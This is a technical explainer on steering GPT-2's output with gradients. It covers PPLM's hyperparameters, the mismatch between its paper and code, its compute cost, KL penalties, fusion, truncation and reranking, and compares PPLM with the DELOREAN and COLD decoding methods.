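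| Detoxification (classifier) | 10 | 0.02 | 1 | all tokens | current gradient | the only one |

The step sizes in the first row are not comparable with the others, because γ changes what α means. With γ = 1, sentiment steering can shift each layer by up to 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 for a single token. For a topic, the limit is 3 × 0.01/√M, where M is the length of the largest gradient. This is about 0.013 if M = 5 and 0.3 if M = 0.01. Determining which kind of steering is stronger therefore requires the actual gradient lengths.

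These values are also meant for prefixes that suit the objective. For odd pairings, such as "The pizza" with military words or "My dog died" with positive sentiment, the researchers raised α to 0.02 or 0.03, two or three times its usual value.

In the table, γ = 1.5 appears only with the running maximum, which is the safe combination. Uber AI's script defaults to γ = 1.5 for every objective but applies the running maximum only when a word list is the sole objective. A user who keeps the default with a classifier, alone or combined with a word list, gets the combination in which small gradients cause large steps. The script prints a warning that using a classifier and a word list together "is not optimized".

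### The window of five tokens

When steering with word lists, Dathathri and colleagues update only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which they found made the passages more fluent. Each position leaves this window after five rounds of three updates, so it gets at most 15. Classifier steering has no window, so a token near the start of a 50-token passage can go through nearly 500 updates.

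With γ = 1, all the updated tokens share one step of length α in each layer, so each token tends to move less when more tokens are updated. If the gradient were spread evenly, each of five tokens would move by α/√5 and each of 50 by α/√50, about a third as far.

The released code differs from this description. Uber AI's script implements the window as a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the gradient, with ones in the first five positions and zeros in the rest. GPT-2 stores its history from the oldest token to the newest, so the mask allows updates to the five oldest tokens and blocks updates to the recent ones. The mask has no effect until the history is longer than five tokens. After that, every update goes to the opening of the text, which is usually the user's prefix and perhaps a word or two more. An older version of the script builds the mask in the same order.

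If the topic experiments ran on this code, their results came from repeatedly updating the hidden states at the start of each passage. That would undermine the explanation that a window of recent tokens helps, though it would not make the measured success rates wrong. It would also remove the limit of 15 updates per position, since the same five positions would get three updates for every new token. Anyone reimplementing PPLM should try both windows, because the paper and the code describe different methods.

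Dathathri and colleagues also expected the window to save computation. But the script computes the gradient for the whole history before applying the mask, so the window saves no computation on the backward pass. The script uses no window by default, so a user has to set the five-token window explicitly.

### Counting the passes

Ordinary generation needs one forward pass per new token. The steps above need several more, and the classifier needs two forward passes per update, one for the latest token and one for the soft token.

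| Work for one new token | Word list, m = 3 | Classifier, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| Scoring during the updates | 3 forward | 20 forward |
| Gradients | 3 backward | 10 backward |
| Final distribution | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| Total | 5 forward, 3 backward | 22 forward, 10 backward |

In general, word lists need m + 2 forward passes and m backward passes, and classifiers need 2m + 2 forward passes and m backward passes. Each backward pass for a classifier goes through the two forward passes before it, so it takes about twice as much computation as one for a word list. With frozen weights, a backward pass through the model takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. By that rough measure, a word list takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary generation, and a classifier takes about 42 times as much. A later section gives measured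 running times.

The count is based on each forward pass handling a single token, but Uber AI's script reruns the unmodified model on the entire text at each step. Storing a second history without the shifts would avoid these reruns on the full text. The first token also needs an extra pass to build the history of the prefix.

Reranking multiplies the computation again. The sentiment experiments generated ten passages for each one they kept, which comes to 220 forward and 100 backward passes per token kept.

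The script has an option to steer only the start of a passage, but using it doesn't save time. The option sets the step size to zero after a chosen number of tokens, and the loop still runs all its passes and multiplies the resulting gradient by zero. The earlier shifts stay in the history. Stopping early may improve the text, as a later section covers.

Another option sets how many tokens ahead the classifier evaluates, with a default of one. Each extra position adds a forward pass to every update. The script feeds in the same soft token each time instead of predicting a new one. With a setting of three, the classifier therefore receives that token three times in a row, which is a poor approximation of how the sentence will continue.

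### Settings that do not transfer between versions

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues provide two versions of PPLM in their code repository. One folder holds the language model and classifiers from the paper, and the main directory holds newer code with a different GPT-2 model and sentiment classifier. The widely used Transformers library has its own version. They warn that the best settings for the main code and the Transformers version are "roughly off by a factor of 5" from the paper's. They recommend using the paper's folder for comparisons that rely on the published settings, and retuning the settings for any other use.

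The warning doesn't specify which settings it covers or whether they should go up or down, and the example commands beside it don't resolve this. The topic example uses a step size of α = 0.03, three times the paper's usual value for topics, and the sentiment example uses 0.04, a third more than the paper's usual value for sentiment. But the examples steer "The potato" toward military words and "My dog died" toward positive sentiment, and the paper also used larger steps for such odd pairings.

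A fivefold difference is easily enough to spoil a comparison. In the potato passages, the text is readable science at α = 0.01 but repeats "experiment" endlessly at 0.05. If a rival method beats the Transformers version of PPLM run with the paper's settings, the reason may simply be that PPLM was badly tuned.

*PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports a test of the published notebook with the prompt "The potato" and the military word list. With the default settings, only one of three passages contained a military word, and it read more like a text about cooking. Raising the step size and KL weight, as the developers advise, put military words in all three passages, but none made a real connection to potatoes. The repository code gave similar results, and the PPLM paper's own example contained many more military words than these passages did. A few passages are weak evidence about quality,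 but they confirm that the default settings don't produce text like the paper's examples.

The same experimenters then tried 400 random combinations of four settings, including step sizes from 0 to 0.1. For each combination they generated five texts of 20 tokens for each of 31 pairs of prompt and word list, or 62,000 texts. Larger steps went with lower perplexity and fewer distinct n-grams. Repetition would explain both, so a user who tunes for perplexity alone could end up choosing the settings that cause loops. The experimenters did not measure whether the texts were on topic, and they did not vary m, γ or the window, so the search can't show which settings steer best.

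### Langevin sampling

The need for so much tuning suggests that PPLM's updates do not draw samples from p(x) · p(a|x). If they did, that distribution would determine how strong the steering should be, and the settings would only affect how quickly and accurately PPLM sampled from it.

Langevin sampling draws samples from a probability distribution when only the slope of the log probability is easy to compute. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from any state and repeatedly changes it at random, under a rule that makes the chain visit each state in proportion to its probability. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, give two conditions that together guarantee this. The chain must have some chance of being in any state after enough steps, wherever it started. If its state already follows the target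 distribution, one more step must leave that distribution unchanged.

The simplest such rule adds random noise to the current state and then decides whether to accept the move. It works in theory but explores slowly, because its steps have no sense of direction. Langevin sampling adds a push uphill:

x′ = x + (σ²/2) · ∇log p(x) + noise with variance σ²

It then accepts the new state with probability

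min{ 1, p(x′) q(x|x′) / ( p(x) q(x′|x) ) }

where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. After a rejection, the chain stays where it is. This acceptance step, named after Metropolis and Hastings, corrects the error that comes from taking steps of finite size.

A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 shows what each part does. The slope of its log probability at x is −x. With σ² = 0.2, the rule becomes x′ = 0.9x + noise, and the chain settles into a bell curve with variance 1.05, slightly too wide. With σ² = 0.02, the variance is 1.005. The acceptance step would remove the remaining error, so dropping it loses only a little accuracy when the steps are small. Without noise, the rule for σ² = 0.2 is x′ = 0.9x, and the sampler becomes an optimiser, with every run ending at the peak, 0, whatever its starting point.

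For images, Nguyen and colleagues kept the noise but dropped the acceptance step, because it requires computing p(x) itself. They warned that without noise, results vary only with the starting point and tend to converge on one or a few typical images. *COLD Decoding* also adds noise at every update when it revises a passage of text.

PPLM's update is gradient ascent, with no noise or acceptance step in either the published formula or Uber AI's script. Two passages with the same words so far and the same settings therefore get the same ΔH. Dathathri and colleagues describe the update only as "inspired by" the approximate Langevin sampler, which is fair. The developers' article for Uber goes further and says that PPLM approximately implements the sampler, though it also mentions "important differences". *Truth Forest* (2023), a paper on making language models more truthful, describes PPLM's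 updates as an approximate Langevin process that yields an approximate sample from p(x|a).

Adding noise would not be enough to make that description accurate. Langevin sampling needs a push proportional to the slope, so that it shrinks near a peak, but with γ = 1 PPLM's steps have the same length everywhere. PPLM also takes only 3 to 10 steps, whereas a sampler would run until its starting point no longer mattered. And because PPLM never revises a token, a poor third word stays in the text no matter how badly it fits the later words. Langevin sampling can be applied to hidden states, though. *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion* (2023) applies it to the hidden representations of a model that designs proteins.

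The toy vocabulary allows a direct test on a single token. Suppose a scorer gives a text a 0.8 probability of having the attribute if it continues with "your" and 0.2 if it continues with any other word. Multiplying these scores by the original probabilities and rescaling gives the exact target: 0.30 for "all", 0.23 for "the", 0.41 for "your" and 0.06 for "that". Gradient ascent on the log of the average score, applied to the logits with a step size of 1 and no safeguards, does not stop at this target. It raises the probability of "your" from 0.15 to 0.39 after three steps, 0.50 after four and 0.84 after ten, and the probability keeps heading toward 1.

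The ascent also distorts the proportions among the other words. They all have the same score, so the exact target keeps "all" 5.5 times as likely as "that". After three steps of ascent, it is only 3.8 times as likely, because each word's slope is proportional to its probability and the common words lose the most. The KL penalty and the blend with the unmodified distribution limit the ascent, but the user chooses their strength, as well as m and α.

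PPLM still produces varied text, because it draws each token at random and each draw changes the gradients that follow. This makes it less likely than the noiseless image methods to produce the same result every time. But users can't estimate from its passages how common different kinds of positive or scientific text are in p(x|a), or, for example, how often a model would mention some fact given a certain tone.

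Even methods that add noise can fail to sample from their target distribution. Du and colleagues examined three that steer whole passages, including COLD and MuCoLA. MuCoLA moves token embeddings using gradients and noise, then replaces each with the nearest real token's embedding. They built a language model with a vocabulary of two tokens, small enough that they could compute the target distribution exactly. COLD's long-run distribution was far from the target. MuCoLA's was close for some step sizes but not correct for any.

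Their remedy is to propose only real tokens, favoring those near the point the gradient leads to, and then apply the acceptance step. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) also uses gradients to propose real tokens, but alternates these proposals with ordinary generation biased toward the proposed tokens. In their experiments, Du and colleagues found that correct samplers generally produced more fluent text and followed the control objective more closely, although correctness doesn't guarantee better text, since an incorrect sampler's errors may happen to help.

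## Keeping the output close to the unmodified model

PPLM keeps its output close to the unmodified model by adding a KL penalty to every update and sampling each token from a blend of the steered and unmodified distributions. After generating several passages, it discards the repetitive ones and ranks the rest.

### The KL penalty

Write p for the unmodified next-token distribution and p̃ for the steered one. The full objective for each update is

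J(ΔH) = log p(a | H + ΔH) − λ · KL(p̃‖p), with λ = 0.01

PPLM adds the two terms before the backward pass, so a single gradient serves both. The penalty is what brings p(x) into the update. Written out,

KL(p̃‖p) = −Σ p̃(w) ln p(w) − (entropy of p̃)

Lowering this moves probability toward tokens that the unmodified model considers likely, and keeps p̃ from piling up on a few of them.

A weight of 0.01 makes the penalty very weak. Suppose the words on a topic list have a total probability S, and steering raises that total almost to 1 while keeping the listed words in proportion. The attribute term and the KL divergence both increase by ln(1/S), so the weighted penalty is one hundredth of the gain. For S = 0.001, the gain is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.07. Replacing every word the model would have chosen with a listed word therefore always increases the objective. With a weight of 1 and the same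 S, the objective would peak at a total probability of about 0.18.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give the general form of this trade-off. If a method maximises an expected reward R minus λ times the KL divergence, and can choose any distribution at all, the best one is proportional to p(x) · exp(R/λ). Taking log p(a|x) as the reward turns this into

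p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/λ)

With λ = 1 this is the Bayes target, p(x) · p(a|x). With λ = 0.01 the attribute score is raised to the hundredth power. In the earlier example, where "your" scored 0.8 and every other word 0.2, this multiplies the odds of "your" by 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, instead of by 4, so in practice no other word would appear. The formula fits PPLM's objectives only loosely, because they take the log of an average score rather than the average of the log. Even so, the penalty is unlikely to be what keeps PPLM near its target. PPLM probably stays near it mainly because it takes only a few short steps.

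The penalty can tilt the direction of a step. For a word list whose total probability S starts at 0.001, the penalty's pull on the odds of the listed words is about 3 percent of the attribute's push once S reaches 0.5, and 11 percent at 0.99. Among changes that raise the attribute score equally, the penalty also favours the one that disturbs the other words least. It has no effect on the first update of a passage, because p̃ and p are then identical and the slope of the KL divergence is zero. With γ = 1, as in classifier steering, every step has length α whatever the penalty's weight, so a heavier penalty changes only the direction in which the history moves.

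The order of the two distributions matters too. KL(p̃‖p) is large when steering puts probability on tokens that are nearly impossible under the unmodified model, but it grows little when steering drops good ones. Removing "that" from the toy vocabulary and rescaling the rest gives a divergence of only 0.08. Discarding half of the original probability gives ln 2, or 0.007 after weighting, so the penalty does almost nothing to prevent dull, narrow text. Uber AI's script also raises tiny unmodified probabilities to about 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the weighted penalty at about 0.35, however improbable the token is under the unmodified model.

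Changes of equal length to the hidden states can have very different effects on the output, so penalising length is simpler but doesn't reliably limit those effects. Entesari and colleagues show that for small changes just before the final layer, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the resulting logit changes, weighted by the unmodified probabilities. For the toy step that raised the probability of "your" from 0.15 to 0.24, this gives 0.025, compared with an exact value of 0.03. A steering method that used this approximation as its penalty reached the highest average reward in six of seven tests on models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, but its coherence and diversity were only comparable to those of plain reranking.

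Where a method intervenes also affects the divergence. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, used gradients to steer either the attention queries or the main hidden state passed from block to block. On a grid path-planning task, steering the queries achieved comparable success while shifting next-token probabilities much less. The comparison did not include steering keys and values, as PPLM does, so where PPLM would fall remains an open question.

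### Geometric fusion

After the last update, PPLM has two distributions for the next token. It samples from a weighted geometric mean of them:

p_fused(w) = p̃(w)^γgm · p(w)^(1−γgm) / Z

Z rescales the result to sum to one. The fused distribution equals the steered one at γgm = 1 and the unmodified one at γgm = 0. Dathathri and colleagues used 0.8 for religion, 0.9 for the other topics and for detoxification, and 0.95 for sentiment.

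These values pull the output only weakly toward the unmodified model. At γgm = 0.9, a token with an unmodified probability of 10⁻⁶ gets a factor of (10⁻⁶)^0.1 = 0.25, and a token with an unmodified probability of 0.5 gets 0.93. Fusion therefore shifts the odds between the two tokens by less than a factor of four. At γgm = 0.5, the factors are 0.001 and 0.71, and the odds shift by a factor of about 700.

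The last column of the next table covers a hypothetical case in which steering has raised the implausible token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 and lowered the plausible token's from 0.5 to 0.25, making the implausible token twice as likely as the plausible one before fusion.

| γgm | Factor at p = 10⁻⁶ | Factor at p = 0.5 | Shift in odds | Implausible : plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 2 : 1 |
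| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.9 times | 1 : 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 3.7 times | 1 : 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 14 times | 1 : 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 707 times | 1 : 500 |

When γgm is 0.9, a token that the unmodified model would generate one time in a million comes up half as often as that model's most likely token. The example command for military text in Dathathri and colleagues' code repository sets γgm to 0.99, which shifts these odds by only 14 percent.

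The fused distribution equals p(w) · (p̃(w)/p(w))^γgm, rescaled to sum to one. Fusion therefore keeps a fraction γgm of steering's change to a token's log-odds. At γgm = 0.9, it undoes a tenth of each change, good or bad. Unlike a smaller step size, fusion weakens steering only in the current draw, because the shifts in the key-value history remain at full strength and carry over to the next token.

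A geometric mean works better here than an ordinary average because it is small if either probability is small enough, although at γgm = 0.9 the unmodified model's probability has to be tiny to have much effect. An ordinary average of 90 percent steered and 10 percent unmodified would leave the implausible token at a probability of 0.45. It would also restore a tenth of the original probability of every word that steering had suppressed, which would be a poor result in detoxification.

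The idea came from machine translation. In *Simple Fusion*, Stahlberg, Cross and Stoyanov (2018) combined a translation model with a fixed language model by multiplying their next-token probabilities, so that the language model could provide fluency. Adding the probabilities instead worked less well. They trained the translation model from scratch as part of this combination, so it learned to supply only what the language model lacked. On its own, the translation model predicted text badly, with a perplexity of 114 compared with 23 for an ordinary translation model.

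PPLM has no such training. It combines two fixed distributions with a weight that the user picks, which is closer to an older method called shallow fusion. For translation from English to Turkish, Stahlberg and colleagues measured 11.56 BLEU (a score of overlap with a reference translation) without a language model, 11.61 with shallow fusion and 12.27 with their trained version, so most of the benefit came from the training that PPLM lacks. In a variant for Estonian to English, single-word matches with the reference rose by 2 percent and four-word matches by 12 percent, which suggests that the language model mainly improved how words follow one another.

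No single mixing weight is safe for every pair of distributions. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) reports mixing style models, built from different collections of text, into a language model's logits. With a *Don Quixote* style, the language model's perplexity on the output fell from 43 to 21 at a weight of 0.1 but exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. With a scientific-paper style, perplexity was already above 6,000 at 0.15. Similarly, a γgm that works for one topic and step size may fail for another.

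### Which tokens stay in the draw

PPLM then applies top-k sampling with k = 10. Uber AI's script does this after fusion, so the ten candidates are the tokens with the highest fused probabilities. Even a token that was very unlikely under the unmodified model can be among them if steering raises its probability enough.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) truncates before steering rather than after. It keeps the unmodified model's top candidates and sets every other logit to minus infinity. It then steers by adding the difference between the logits of two other language models, one trained on wanted text and one on unwanted text. Steering can therefore reorder the candidates but cannot introduce a new one.

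Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "telescope". Its unmodified probability after "So long and thanks for" is 10⁻⁶, and steering toward science raises it to 0.50. The sampler keeps three tokens, and γgm is 0.9.

| Token | Unmodified | Steered | Fused | Draw from top 3 fused | Draw from top 3 unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
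| your | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | excluded | 0.22 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | excluded | excluded |
| telescope | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 | excluded |

Truncating by the fused distribution produces "So long and thanks for telescope" about one time in four, while truncating by the unmodified distribution never produces it, even with a larger step size.

Sampling only from the unmodified model's most likely tokens limits how far steering can go. If the prefix is about potatoes and the topic's word list is military, the ten most likely next tokens may include no listed word for a long stretch, and steering can then only favor ordinary words that lead slightly closer to the topic. A larger candidate set allows more steering. FUDGE uses the unmodified model's 200 most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach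 a total such as 0.9. This set is small where the next word is nearly certain and large where many words are plausible, which suits steering better than a fixed k. For a topic that fits the prefix, truncating by the unmodified model seems the better default, since it rules out the tokens that fusion at 0.9 lets through.

### Filtering and ranking finished passages

PPLM's last safeguard works on finished text. It generates ten passages, discards the repetitive ones, and ranks the others by the attribute model's score.

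The repetition filter averages a passage's Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 scores and rejects the passage if the average is below a threshold τ. Dathathri and colleagues set τ to 0.85 for topics and 0.9 for sentiment. For example, a 50-token passage with 35 different tokens, 46 different pairs out of 49 and 47 different triples out of 48 scores 0.70, 0.94 and 0.98. The average is 0.87, which passes the topic threshold but fails the sentiment one. A passage of ten different words followed by "experiment" forty times averages about 0.22 and fails both. These thresholds apply to single passages, but the Dist-1 scores of about 0.36 in the PPLM paper pool many passages, so they can't be used to set τ.

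The filter has to run before the ranking because a passage that keeps repeating the listed words gets the highest word-list score. Without the filter, ranking would therefore select the worst of the ten passages.

Selecting among several passages improves the text a reader sees without changing PPLM's token probabilities. If one steered passage in five is both readable and on topic, a set of ten independent passages will include at least one such passage 89 percent of the time. Selection then depends on whether the score can identify it. A later section gives the measured effects.

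What does change is the distribution of the passages that survive. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the standard formula for the KL divergence between the best of n samples and a single sample:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is close to the true value when the possible outputs far outnumber n, as they do with passages. For n = 10 it gives 1.4. Spread over 50 tokens, that is about 0.03 per token, the same as in the toy step that moved the probability of "your" from 0.15 to 0.24. A hundred samples would raise the total only to 3.6, so each extra sample adds less movement than the last, while the compute required grows in proportion to the number of samples.

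In PPLM, this divergence is measured from the steered distribution, which generated the samples. Ranking by attribute therefore takes the output further from the unmodified model. It still helps fluency indirectly, because a user who can choose among ten passages needs less steering in each. Ranking by the sum of log p(a|x) and log p(x) would account for both the attribute and closeness to the unmodified model. Dathathri and colleagues note that some translation systems rank candidates by this kind of combined score, but PPLM ranks by the attribute score alone. Adding log p(x) would not remove the need for the repetition filter, since the model can assign repetitive loops a high probability.

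Users of Uber AI's script have to add the filter and the ranking themselves, because its generation function returns every sample. When steering with a classifier, the function also returns a score for each sample, computed by running the text through the unmodified model, so a passage can't score well just because its hidden states were shifted. The score omits the last token, which matters little in a long passage.

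### Why these controls do not make a passage coherent

The KL penalty, fusion and truncation all weaken once the output has begun to loop. Each compares two distributions for one token, given the text so far, and steering has already shaped that text. Suppose the unmodified model gives "experiment" a probability of 0.001 in a normal sentence and 0.6 after several repetitions. At γgm = 0.9, the factor that fusion applies to the word then rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The KL divergence for making the word certain falls from 6.9 to 0.5. The word is also now the unmodified model's top candidate, so truncation keeps it.

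Steering can also make the meaning of a passage incoherent. When Dathathri and colleagues steered "The potato" toward space, GPT-2 wrote that a biologist had discovered the potato beetle in a remote part of Mars, then that Mars has seen two planets, which it called giant stars. Each phrase follows acceptably from the few words before it, but no term in the objective compares the end of the passage with its beginning.

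Small divergences also add up, so a limit that looks strict for one token can permit very large changes in a long text. Entesari and colleagues write the divergence of a whole passage as the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the steered model generates. At 0.03 per token, a 50-token passage has a divergence of 1.5, which is enough for the steered model to always write a kind of passage that the unmodified model would write about once in 4.5 attempts. Over 500 tokens the divergence is 15, enough to always write a kind that the unmodified model would write about once in 3 million attempts.

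A penalty on one token at a time also leaves out part of the gradient. Entesari and colleagues split the exact gradient of a passage's divergence from the unmodified model into a change's effect at the current token and its effect at later tokens, through the words it makes more likely. PPLM's penalty omits the later effect, so it can't discourage a word that fits now but leads to a sentence the model can finish only awkwardly. Entesari and colleagues prove a bound on the missing part for steering just before the final layer, and this bound shrinks with the square of the steering strength. They have no such guarantee for large changes or for changes to the key-value history.

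Filtering and ranking are applied to the whole passage, but they measure only repetition and the attribute, so the story of the beetle on Mars could pass both. Even a method that matched p(x) perfectly would produce text no more coherent than the unmodified model's, and GPT-2's text often becomes incoherent without steering.

### Which control to tighten first

If the output is poor, the step size α should be reduced first. This limits the damage before it reaches the history, whereas fusion and truncation only limit how much a damaged history affects each sampled token. Dathathri and colleagues also put this first in their advice for repetitive output, ahead of raising the KL weight, lowering γgm and stopping the updates early. If the attribute then becomes too weak, generating more passages and ranking them is safer than raising α again, as long as the filter runs before the ranking.

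When most of a passage reads well but a few words make no sense, the problem is in the sampling step. Restricting sampling to the unmodified model's candidates removes such words directly and requires no extra passes, because PPLM has already computed that distribution. If this excludes too many topic words, lowering γgm from 0.9 to 0.8 is a milder alternative.

The KL weight should be tuned last. Doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 changes very little, and a weight large enough to matter requires a new search for the step size. The random search in the ICLR Blog Track article covered KL weights from 0 to 0.1 and γgm from 0 to 1. Higher values of both were associated with lower perplexity, but a higher γgm was also associated with fewer distinct n-grams, so tuning γgm for perplexity alone risks producing loops, as it does with the step size.

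Standard safeguards can still fail when the steps are large. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM with a KL weight of 0.01 and γgm of 0.9, but its average fluency in sentiment steering was poor, which they traced to occasional passages with extremely high perplexity. Their step size was 0.20, nearly seven times the PPLM paper's value for sentiment. They had chosen it in a small search on toxicity prompts and did not have the computing budget to repeat the search for sentiment.

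If a smaller step doesn't stop the repetition, decoding needs a control that takes into account more than the next token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which concerns steering vectors, uses a repetition penalty that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The penalty prevents some loops during decoding, whereas PPLM's filter can only discard the finished passage. It also lowers the scores of words that a passage needs to repeat, such as "potato" in a text about potatoes, so it should be mild.

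## Revising a whole passage with forward and backward passes

PPLM never revises a word after generating it, which is a serious limitation when the text has to fit something that comes later. Suppose the task is to write the middle sentence of a story that opens with Ray making his daughter a swing and ends with Ray running to her to make sure she is okay. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, so a continuation of the opening takes no account of the ending.

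Write X for the opening, Y for the missing middle and Z for the ending. Bayes' rule gives the target:

p(Y|X, Z) ∝ p(Y|X) · p(Z|X, Y)

The second factor is the probability that the model gives the ending after reading the opening and the middle. PPLM could use the logarithm of this probability as an attribute score, but it would have to score unfinished text. After only "She", the ending's probability is a poor guide to whether "fell" or "smiled" should come next. The probability is more informative once the sentence is complete, but by then PPLM can no longer change the sentence.

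### The two passes of DELOREAN

Qin, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Back to the Future*, introduced DELOREAN, which drafts the whole middle and then revises it repeatedly. It stores the draft as a set of logits for each of N positions. GPT-2 reads these positions as soft tokens, so a gradient can pass from the ending back to every position in the draft. The method has six steps:

1. Continue the opening for N tokens, always taking the most probable one, and keep the logits as the first draft.
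2. Backward pass: compute the loss −log p(Z|X, draft) and move the draft's logits down its gradient. Call the result ỹᵇ.
3. Forward pass: starting at the first position, compute the logits that GPT-2 gives for position n after the opening and the revised positions before n. Call these ỹᶠ.
4. Mix the two, and let GPT-2 read the mixture before it moves to position n + 1: ỹₙ = γ · ỹₙᶠ + (1 − γ) · ỹₙᵇ
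5. When the forward pass is complete, turn the mixed logits into a sentence and store it as a candidate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 T times, then rank the candidates and keep the best.

The mixing weight γ is unrelated to the γ in PPLM's step length. Qin, Shwartz and colleagues used N = 15, T = 20 and γ = 0.88 to fill in missing middles, with 20 small gradient updates in each backward pass. One sentence therefore takes 400 updates. The forward pass can generate up to 30 tokens to complete the sentence, and DELOREAN cuts off any fragment left at the end.

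DELOREAN also applies the loss after each prefix of the draft, including prefixes that end mid-sentence. It therefore still relies partly on the unreliable scores described above, but it can correct the words those scores lead to.

### How the forward pass protects fluency

Averaging logits is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the two distributions, so step 4 is a form of the geometric fusion that PPLM uses. But PPLM typically gives 90 percent of the weight to the steered distribution, while DELOREAN gives 88 percent to GPT-2's own prediction. If GPT-2 ranks one token above another, the first backward pass has to shift the difference between their logits by more than eight times its original size to reverse the order. In PPLM, a shift of about 1.1 times is enough.

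The swing story shows the effect. Suppose the first draft begins "She loved" and has the following invented logits for the second position.

| Token | GPT-2's logit | After the backward pass | Mixed, γ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| loved | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.64 |
| fell | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.68 |
| okay | −8.0 | 12.0 | −5.60 |

Language models tend to repeat recent words, so putting "okay" in the middle could raise the probability of the ending, which contains "okay", more than any other word would. The backward pass alone would produce "She okay". Mixing prevents this because it gives most of the weight to GPT-2's logits, and GPT-2's logit for "okay" is very low. Mixing also raises "fell" just above "loved", since both were already plausible under GPT-2.

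At the third position, GPT-2 reads a soft token that is about half "fell", so it gives a higher logit to words such as "off" even without a gradient update. The next backward pass starts from a draft that is partly about a fall. The forward pass thus spreads a change at one position to the words after it.

The same mixing limits how far repeated backward passes can shift the logits for a single word. Suppose GPT-2's logits at a position stay the same and every backward pass moves the draft by the same amount d. The mixed logits then differ from GPT-2's by 0.12d after one iteration and 0.134d after two, and the difference levels off at about 0.136d, whereas PPLM's shifts accumulate in the key-value history. DELOREAN is therefore less likely to get stuck in a loop, but the constraint may also have no visible effect. In one story, Arnold is scared of cats in the first sentence and dumps his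 girlfriend in the last. DELOREAN wrote that he was afraid of the dark, as the unsteered model did.

### Tests on missing middles and changed stories

Qin, Shwartz and colleagues tested DELOREAN with the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on ART, a dataset of first and last sentences from short everyday stories. For 100 stories, crowdworkers rated how well each middle fitted the opening, the ending and both together. The scores run from 0 to 1.

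| Source of the middle | Fits opening | Fits ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| GPT-2, best of 20 by ranking | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DELOREAN, with ranking | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| People | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

In the first two rows, GPT-2's input had the ending before the opening, so it contained the same information DELOREAN used. The ranking used BERT, which was trained in part to predict whether one sentence follows another.

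Ranking raised the score for fitting both sentences by 0.128, and replacing ordinary samples with DELOREAN's drafts added another 0.061. Roughly two thirds of the improvement over plain GPT-2 therefore came from ranking the candidates. *Back to the Future* also describes ranking as essential to DELOREAN's performance, based on preliminary tests, but gives no scores for DELOREAN without it.

Direct comparisons showed a smaller advantage. Raters preferred DELOREAN to ranked GPT-2 in 27 percent of cases and ranked GPT-2 in 23 percent, with the rest tied. They preferred the fine-tuned model to DELOREAN by 36 percent to 21, and human writing to DELOREAN by 86 percent to 3. The gradient helped most with fitting the ending, as intended.

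The second dataset, TimeTravel, changes the second sentence of a five-sentence story and requires a new ending that fits the change but stays close to the original. Here the loss is the KL divergence between the original ending's tokens and the draft. The backward pass pulls the draft toward the old wording, and the forward pass pulls it toward what the new events make likely. In one story, Tara orders a shirt online instead of going to the mall. DELOREAN replaced browsing in stores with a delivery and kept the last sentence, in which she looks forward to wearing the shirt.

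Of the three systems compared, DELOREAN best balanced coherence with closeness to the original. Raters gave it 1.66 for coherence and 1.54 for closeness. Ranked GPT-2 was more coherent (1.80) but strayed further from the original (1.25). A model fine-tuned to reconstruct endings scored only 1.23 for coherence because it copied the old ending word for word 84 percent of the time. DELOREAN also had the highest BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to a reference text, at 63.36. But endings written by people scored only 61.87, so BERTScore is a poor guide to quality on this task.

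### COLD puts fluency into the objective

DELOREAN alternates between the constraint and fluency. Qin, Welleck and colleagues, in *COLD Decoding*, combined both in a single objective, which they call an energy. Lower energy is better, and for a missing middle it falls as a weighted sum of four terms rises:

- how well the draft matches GPT-2's predictions from left to right (weight 0.3)
- how well it matches the predictions of a second model that reads from right to left (0.2)
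- the log probability of the ending after the draft (about 0.48)
- the draft's overlap with keywords from the ending (about 0.02)

COLD starts from the logits of an ordinary continuation and updates them 2,000 times at ten positions. Each update follows the gradient and adds random noise, as in Langevin sampling. The noise is large at first, so that the updates try a wider range of drafts, and shrinks to a hundredth of that size by the end. GPT-2 then finishes the sentence. COLD produces 16 samples for each story and selects one by the perplexity of the sample and its surrounding sentences taken together.

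The fluency term compares two distributions at every position. If pₜ is GPT-2's next-token distribution after the earlier part of the draft and qₜ is the draft's own distribution, the term is

Σₜ Σ_w pₜ(w) · ln qₜ(w)

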